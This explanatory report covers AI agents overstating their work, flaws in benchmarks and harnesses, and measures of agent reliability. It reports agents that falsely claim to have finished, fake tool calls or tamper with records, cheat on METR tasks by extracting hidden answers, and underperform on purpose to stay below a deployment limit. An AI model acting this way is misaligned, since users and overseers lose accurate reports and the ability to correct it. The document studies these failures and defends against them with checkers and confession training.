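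This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually long and difficult tasks, and he expects the problem to appear much less in ordinary programming. OverclaimBench gives broader evidence of the behaviour but did not test how the models acquired it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that easy training tasks are another possible cause, besides graders that reward convincing reports. If the tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, training never taught them to make their reports depend on whether they had done the work.

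Carelessness and lost context, rather than a tendency to flatter, can explain some cases. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, which suggests that it was finishing early to avoid being cut off. An agent may also trust an earlier agent's notes, or assume that its subagents read everything. But lost context is a poor explanation for an agent that opened only one of 240 proofs, because it had read very little that it could forget. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, which is hard to explain as losing track of the last few files.

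The best evidence of deliberate concealment comes from a very different setting, a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to beat a cybersecurity evaluation. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and that agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records had tried out ways of tampering with those records. Some agents will therefore falsify evidence under those conditions, but this does not show that an agent that skips half a code review is hiding anything. Greenblatt says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way.

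The agents' readiness to admit gaps is some evidence that they weren't hiding them, but it proves only that the information was available when he asked. An agent may have written its report without considering its record, and looked at the record only after his question.

Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Just before the agent writes its report, researchers could show it a list of the files it has not opened. If false claims of completeness nearly disappear, the agent had probably lost track, but if they continue, forgetting can't be the cause. Researchers could also check whether the errors overstate or understate the work. A merely careless agent should sometimes report less work than it did, while concealment and a habit of seeking apparent success should both produce errors that nearly always make the agent's work look better.

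To test for concealment, researchers could tell some agents that software will compare their reports with the transcript. This warning should affect an agent that is deliberately hiding something more than one that overstates its work out of habit, because the first has a reason to be accurate only when it expects to be caught. The test would not be conclusive, because training might produce a habit that depends on signs of being checked. In the earlier experiment, an OpenAI model broke fewer promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that such habits are possible. Attempts to alter a log or fake a tool result would be much stronger evidence of intent than anything an agent writes in a summary.

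For ordinary coding work, the evidence so far fits a learned habit combined with carelessness better than a plan to deceive. A reminder might fix the carelessness, but it probably won't fix a habit that training rewards.

### Checking a report against the record

Asking the agent whether it finished takes almost no effort and often works, but Greenblatt needed more for long, unsupervised tasks. He gave agents an exit checklist and let them stop only after they stated in writing that they had completed it. Some falsely said they had. A separate AI reviewer helped more, although it sometimes accepted well-written excuses and missed cheating more often when he did not tell it what kind to look for. He estimates that measures tailored to his own tasks fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

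For a more systematic check, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into separate claims and compare each one with the transcript. It looks for the kinds of fault they had found in the admitted cases and gives a verdict on each claim, with the evidence for that verdict. They compared it with simply giving the same model the report and the transcript and asking it to find any unfaithful claims.

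On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector's macro-F1, which weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simpler check. The published rates correspond to these approximate counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simpler check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms (among 1,872 faithful claims) | 42 | 78 |

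For example, FaithDetector flagged an agent that had promised a list with "infinite scroll" but built one with a "Load more" button, a mismatch the simpler check missed. In one false alarm, it flagged an agent for not checking that a file existed, although a successful installation would normally create that file.

These results are good enough for deciding which claims a person should check first. They probably overstate the tool's performance somewhat, because the researchers who designed the tool also wrote the labels it had to match, and neither the labels nor the tool covers claims that nobody extracted from the reports. If developers used such a tool as a reward in training, agents might learn to write false claims that it misses.

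Checks like this also need a reliable transcript. If an agent can fake tool calls in the transcript, comparing its report with the transcript proves little, so the harness should store the transcript where the agent can't edit it.

### Reports that come with their evidence

Reports would be easier to check if they included the evidence for their main claims. Yang and colleagues propose listing, for each important claim, the version of the work it refers to, the conditions of any test, the record that supports it and anything left unchecked.

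In one of their cases, an agent tested a software plugin with a stand-in for the program that would normally run it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. The researchers suggest reporting that the plugin had started in 19 milliseconds with the stand-in, and that starting it in the real program "remains to be checked". The user then still gets the useful result and knows what to try next.

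Readers can also catch a careless summary by comparing it with the command output. Another agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, kept only the line saying that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean." The tool can print that line even when it finds errors. A reader who saw the full output beside the claim could have checked whether the tool had found any.

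Some claims need evidence of the final state as well as a record of the commands. Checking the pull request after the upload could show that it had received the new code, which passing tests could not. For a deployment, the equivalent is a health check that reports the version running. The harness can also record some facts itself. OverclaimBench's software counted the files each agent had touched, without AI judgment, and a product could display a similar count next to the agent's summary.

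No one has yet tested whether reports like these lead people to make better decisions. The reports could also become long lists of caveats if developers reward agents only for avoiding false statements. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the report separately from the task and comparing an accurate report with an overstated one and an overcautious one. An agent that updated six of seven screens should say so, since withdrawing the whole claim would hide real progress.

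### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to change what the model reports. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Because o3 was not tested on OverclaimBench, this result doesn't show whether the training helped, but it clearly did not solve the problem for long reviews.

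OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a newer method, in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the main answer, so training gives the model no incentive to hide faults.

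In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, the model wrote that it had failed to meet this requirement.

If a bad answer can fool a grader, a false confession might fool it too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect models to confess honestly. In their example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the grader's tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Lying about the cheat in the confession might also work 50% of the time. But a model that confesses to cheating can point to the exact line where it cheated, which is easy to verify. Telling the truth in the confession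 earns more reward as long as the grader accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time.

An experiment supports this reasoning. The researchers scored both the answers and the confessions with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. As training continued, the model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of its failures.

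OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all answers, including those that followed instructions, so we can't tell from it alone how often a user could rely on a confession to expose a fault. If half of the answers broke an instruction, the model would have failed to confess in about 9% of those cases (4.4/50), but if only a tenth did, the share would be 44%.

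Most of the missed cases came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not detect its own mistake. Confessions should therefore work best when the model has recognised a fault, as it might after skipping files, and worst when it has missed a careless error, such as uploading to the wrong pull request.

Confessions can also leave out the reason for a fault. In one test, the instructions said the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%, which gave the model being tested a motive to answer badly on purpose. After confession training, the model seemed to confess less fully on this test. When Barak and colleagues read the responses, they found it usually admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. They also warn that a model may answer honestly about the faults a confession asks about but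 omit problems nobody thought to ask about.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept. It trained the model on a small scale and tested it mostly on artificial cases, so it is still unknown how well confessions would expose gaps in a real agent's work report. Confessions also don't prevent the fault being confessed. During training, the model can keep the reward for a deceptive answer and get another for admitting the deception, so the method helps only if the user, or software acting for the user, reads the confession before accepting the work.

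## Why test scores and demonstrations overstate readiness

People who choose an AI system for an organisation usually have to decide before it has done any of their work, so they rely on demonstrations and benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. A system's score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well it will do the organisation's work.

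A demonstration is weaker evidence than a benchmark because it usually shows a single run. If an agent completes a task 30% of the time, someone who films five attempts has an 83% chance of capturing at least one success.

### Faulty and leaked tests

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Barkan and colleagues used for their longer tasks, contains 500 faults from public software projects. A model receives a description of the fault and the code from before it was repaired. It succeeds only if its own repair passes every hidden test.

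OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

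The 59.4% is a share of the problems that o3 found hard, and the engineers did not check the other 362. That share comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed only those 82 would score 83.6%, while the best score at the time was 80.9%. Flaws in the tests may therefore have caused many of the models' remaining failures.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect. The faults and their original repairs are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, and each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that had seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release history. So a model that remembers the answer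 can pass a faulty test that a sound repair would fail.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. In a separate review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken.

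Some tests were too strict, so a few of the repairs that Kaddour and colleagues counted as failures on this benchmark may have been correct. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, at most 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original repair or passed because the test checked too little, and we can't tell which from the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied repairs from the projects' records of past changes.

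### The software around the model

Even when a test's tasks are sound, the score depends on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and its scores compare how many actions a model needs with how many people need. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two harnesses. The table shows the results for three of the six settings for how much the model reasons, with the cost of each run.

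| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. The model scored higher with those features at the lowest reasoning setting than without them at the highest.

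OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the effect in July, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

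OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its products use. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every developer, so that the comparison is fair. Both positions are reasonable, but comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage, although only the second score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

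The most relevant score for a buyer is the one from the harness most like the one they will use. A company that connects Astra to its own software without those memory features has no reason to expect the higher figure. Neither figure is much evidence of how well Astra would do office work, since, as ARC Prize points out, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Cheating during the test

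METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could not settle on a figure because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

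| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three ways of scoring cheating to give a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do.

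The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to use the model, because a program that passes the tests without working is of no use to them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Cheating may be rarer in ordinary work, though. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often the model cheats.

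### Picking the best of many results

Developers can also raise a score without cheating, by testing many versions and publishing only the best. Suppose each version has the same true score, μ, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest of n measurements then averages

μ + c × σ

where c is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a true score of 1,200 and an error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions would average about 1,220.

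In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that developers could test private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its users' votes, without having to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in early 2025 before releasing Llama 4.

The researchers, most of them at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the difference was noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

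The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent estimates from simulations, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that implies an error of about 5 points per measurement, which is plausible with that many votes. New votes after release should remove gains from this kind of luck.

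New votes won't remove real differences between versions. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, although even these margins of error overlap slightly. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find their best model, but the test finds the version that voters like best, and raters can prefer confident or agreeable answers that are wrong. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an extreme case. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was customised for human preference.

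The rules are now tighter. By September 2025, LMArena (now Arena) was marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model received enough new votes after release. It also kept a public list of retired models. An April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. However, the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on private versions and permanent publication of every score, but the policy includes neither.

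Scores can also change after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered figures. One was the model's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. That much variation is enough to reorder closely ranked products.

### Models that recognise a test

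Tests of conduct are also less reliable because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly. During its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". This matters less for tests of ability, since good conduct is easier to produce on demand than a solution to a programming problem, although a model that recognises a test of ability could cheat or do badly on purpose. A model's beliefs about how it is graded can also change its conduct, as when the OpenAI model kept more promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

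A test that finds no misconduct is therefore ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, because the same monitoring would probably catch worse. METR might become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It argues that ruling out this possibility would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a release. Buyers don't get it either, but they can examine records of what the system did in real use, where it was less likely to treat a task as a test.

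### Leaving out the people

Most benchmarks give the model a complete, well-written question, but users often leave out something important. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference this makes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone has symptoms and must decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

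The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers. The table shows how often a relevant condition was mentioned at each stage.

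| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users' answers contained one, about 47% of the control group's did. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time on average. The chatbot users were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate.

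Participants and models both failed to give each other the information they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were barely better than that at picking out the right ones. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "people struggle to get useful advice" from the AI. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

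Neither medical exam questions nor tests with simulated users would have predicted these results. The models' scores on 236 exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the models. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Language models playing the part of patients got better results than the human participants, and their results were only weakly related to the human ones.

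All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants were also imagining someone else's symptoms, and people who are ill may describe their own more fully. The results may not apply to users with medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. This trial used different cases from the other one and asked for a diagnosis from people who were learning to make them. Together, the trials suggest that the benefit depends heavily on who is using the system, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

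### Advertised accuracy

Sellers sometimes advertise an accuracy figure that holds, at best, for a different kind of input from the one customers will use. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission's complaint, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Tossing a coin would be about 50% accurate. The commission also alleged that the model behind the tool had been trained to classify only academic writing.

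The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the 53% figure. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence. Even if the tool had been 98% accurate on academic essays, that figure would have been little use to a customer checking blog posts, which are outside the tool's operating envelope.

### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer can ask which version of the model produced the advertised score, with what harness, tools and settings, and whether the product on sale is the same. The seller should also disclose how many versions and runs it tried, whether it reported all of them, and how it counted attempts that broke the rules. A dated copy of the answers is useful in case the published figures change. If an outside organisation did the testing, the buyer can also ask what it was free to publish. METR, for example, discloses that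 OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

These answers only help the buyer interpret someone else's test. A trial on the buyer's own recent cases is better evidence, provided that the cases include awkward ones, the seller has not seen them, and they are not on the public web. Someone should first check the marking by hand for good answers it rejects and bad ones it accepts.

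A trial should include the people who will use the system and a comparable group who do the same work in the usual way. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the control group mostly searched the web or relied on what they already knew, and they did better than the chatbot users. Without that group, the researchers would have learned only that chatbot users did worse than the chatbot alone.

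## How reliability is defined and measured

When a buyer runs a trial on their own recent cases, the share of cases a system gets right doesn't show whether it fails on the same few every time or on a different few each day. Two systems with the same share can therefore be very different to work with.

### What a reliability claim has to state

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. A pump's maker can say what counts as a failure, how the customer will run it and for how long. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet do this properly for an AI agent. An agent may break a rule on the way to the right result, users may ask it for almost anything, and the websites and software it works with keep changing.

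Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The definition of failure has to cover the whole system. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component seems to have failed, but the repair is wrong. They would also count a system as successful when it notices that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person, although most benchmarks would give it no credit. The evidence may stop being valid when the developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, so whatever the change affects needs retesting.

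The claim that "the agent is 95% reliable" is too vague to check. A buyer could check a claim that a particular version of the agent issued the correct refund, or passed the case to staff, in 380 of 400 English-language requests received in September.

Rabanser and colleagues do not try to reduce reliability to a single probability. They identified four properties that recur in the standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other dangerous machines, and devised twelve measures of them for agents:

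- Consistency is how far an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is how well its performance holds up when the wording, the data format or the tools change.
- Predictability covers the calibration and discrimination of its stated confidence.
- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how rarely the agent breaks its operating rules and how little harm results when it does.

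### Average accuracy and repeated success

The agents in this table all have an average accuracy of 90%. Pass^8 is the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Pass@8 is the chance that it succeeds at least once in eight attempts.

| Success rate by task | Pass^8 | Pass@8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | almost 100% | 0.64 |
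| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 58% | almost 100% | 0.68 |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the two formulas are

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The first agent's pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Pass^8 has to be calculated for each task and then averaged, because raising the overall average of 90% to the eighth power would give 43% for all three agents. Someone who has run only five attempts at each task can't measure pass^8 directly and has to make an assumption about the other three.

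Pass^k suits work in which every attempt must succeed, such as answering the same refund question for eight customers, while pass@k suits work in which someone can pick out a good attempt and discard the rest. Without a dependable way to pick out good attempts, pass@k overstates how well the system will perform in use. For example, the small model that Suvarna and colleagues tested often chose a failed attempt when it had also produced a successful one.

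Outcome consistency, the last column, is Rabanser and colleagues' measure of whether an agent's results repeat:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With few attempts the measure is a little generous. An agent whose results were pure coin tosses would average 0.2 over five attempts per task, because some tasks would come out the same way five times by luck.

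An agent that fails every task also has a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The most consistent agent is also not always the best choice. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks is easy to manage once its owner knows which tasks those are, but retrying never helps. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task is less consistent, but if a reliable check can spot its failures, one retry raises its success rate to 99%.

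Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money on each attempt. Similar actions make an agent easier to audit, but variety is useful for brainstorming. The researchers suggest leaving out such measures where they conflict with the tool's purpose.

### Robustness and bounded harm

For robustness, the researchers compare an agent's accuracy under changed conditions with its normal accuracy:

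robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1

One measure of reliability divides an agent's accuracy on reworded requests by its accuracy on the original ones. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Changes that cancel out don't affect the score, so an agent still scores 1 if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail.

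For safety, an AI judge reads each transcript and looks for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The judge also rates how serious the errors are, and the researchers convert the ratings to weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score combines how often violations happen with how severe they are:

risk = share of attempts with a violation × average severity of those violations

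safety score = 1 − risk

Princeton's *GPT-5.2*, a results page from the researchers' university, gives figures for the simulated airline customer service in τ-bench. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 5.1% of attempts, with an average severity of 0.625, so its risk was 0.032 and its safety score 0.968. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives figures for a much older model, which broke a rule in 64.1% of attempts, with an average severity of 0.70, so its safety score was 0.551. GPT-5.2 broke rules far less often, but its violations were almost as serious on average.

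The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out, and recommend treating it as a separate requirement, because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.85 on each of the other three and causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of attempts. Its safety score would be 0.99, so including it would raise the overall score to 0.885.

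But the safety score is also an average, so it has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that commits minor violations in 20% of attempts gets the same score, 0.95, as one that commits severe violations in 5%. An airline might tolerate an agent that often commits minor violations but not one that often exposes passengers' data, so it needs the number of violations at each level of severity.

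### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent and never repaired. The chance of completing n steps without an error is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 90% of such tasks, it could fail on only about one step in 950.

Real agents can notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they spoil the result, the chance becomes

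[1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)]ⁿ

With p still at 99%, repairing half the errors raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many errors. But an agent can't repair an error it doesn't notice, and the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were often confident in repairs that had failed. Some steps, such as sending an email, are also hard to undo.

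Failures are seldom independent either. Suppose the average success rate is still 99% per step, but half the tasks carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2% risk at every step. The agent then completes about 57% of 100-step tasks, because its errors are concentrated in tasks that would probably have failed anyway. Dependence can also cause more errors, as when an agent writes a false assumption in its notes and later steps that rely on it go wrong too.

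The same caution applies to agents that check one another. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if they always missed the same ones. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their error rates would be wrong. In other experiments they cite, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

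### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR estimates a model's time horizons by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is where it crosses 80%. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the agent is expected to fail half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, not that it can work unattended for that long.

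How far apart the two horizons are depends on how steeply success falls. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of a task's length halves the odds. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate at length t is then

success rate = h / (h + t)

For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, this gives:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
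|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 minutes |

If the success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, the 50% and 80% horizons are further apart. When task length has to double twice to halve the odds of success, the 80% horizon is 45 minutes instead of 3 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how long a task they can do with few failures.

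Even the 80% horizon doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. At that length, an agent might have an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, or it might always succeed at 80% of the tasks and always fail the rest. METR's curve would look the same in both cases, but pass^8 would be about 17% in the first and 80% in the second.

### How much testing a claim needs

Success rates above 99% matter for unattended work, and testing them takes a surprising number of trials. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

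f ≈ 3/n

Someone who sees no failures in 100 trials can claim only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To claim that it is probably below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in all, and if two fail, about 6,300.

A system that meets the permitted failure rate can easily fail a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted one in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of passing. Developers who want to prove that a system meets the permitted rate should plan a much larger test from the start.

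Repeating a few tasks many times is not a substitute for testing many different ones. The version of τ-bench that Rabanser and colleagues used has 26 tasks, and an agent that solved all 26 every time could still fail on about 11% of similar tasks. This estimate also assumes that the grader catches every failure and that the trial cases resemble future ones. After launch, ten incidents could come from a very unreliable system or a very reliable one, depending on how much it was used. As Pan and colleagues point out, calculating a rate also requires a record of use, such as the number of tasks or tool calls.

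Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest standards. US aviation rules aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By this formula, demonstrating that would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers in such industries also analyse how each part could fail and design the system so that one failure does not cause a disaster.

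### Results from 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 airline tasks and on GAIA's 165 research questions. Each agent attempted each task five times, with its randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs, they made tool calls fail at random or changed details such as field names and date formats. The final version of the paper corrects an error in how an early preprint calculated outcome consistency.

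The published airline scores fit three attempts per task better than five. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 60.3% matches 47 successes in 78 attempts (26 tasks × 3), but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (26 × 5) gives that percentage. If each task was attempted three times, GPT-5.2's outcome consistency of 0.795 means that it had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others. Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks and was almost as consistent, but its accuracy was 20.5% because it failed most of the other tasks every time.

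Princeton's *Benchmark* lists the GAIA scores. These four agents show how loosely accuracy and consistency are related:

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Second-lowest accuracy | 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Lowest accuracy | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

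All 15 agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order. They also spent different amounts of time and money when repeating the same GAIA task. Judging by its score, GPT-5.5's use typically varied by about half its average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem.

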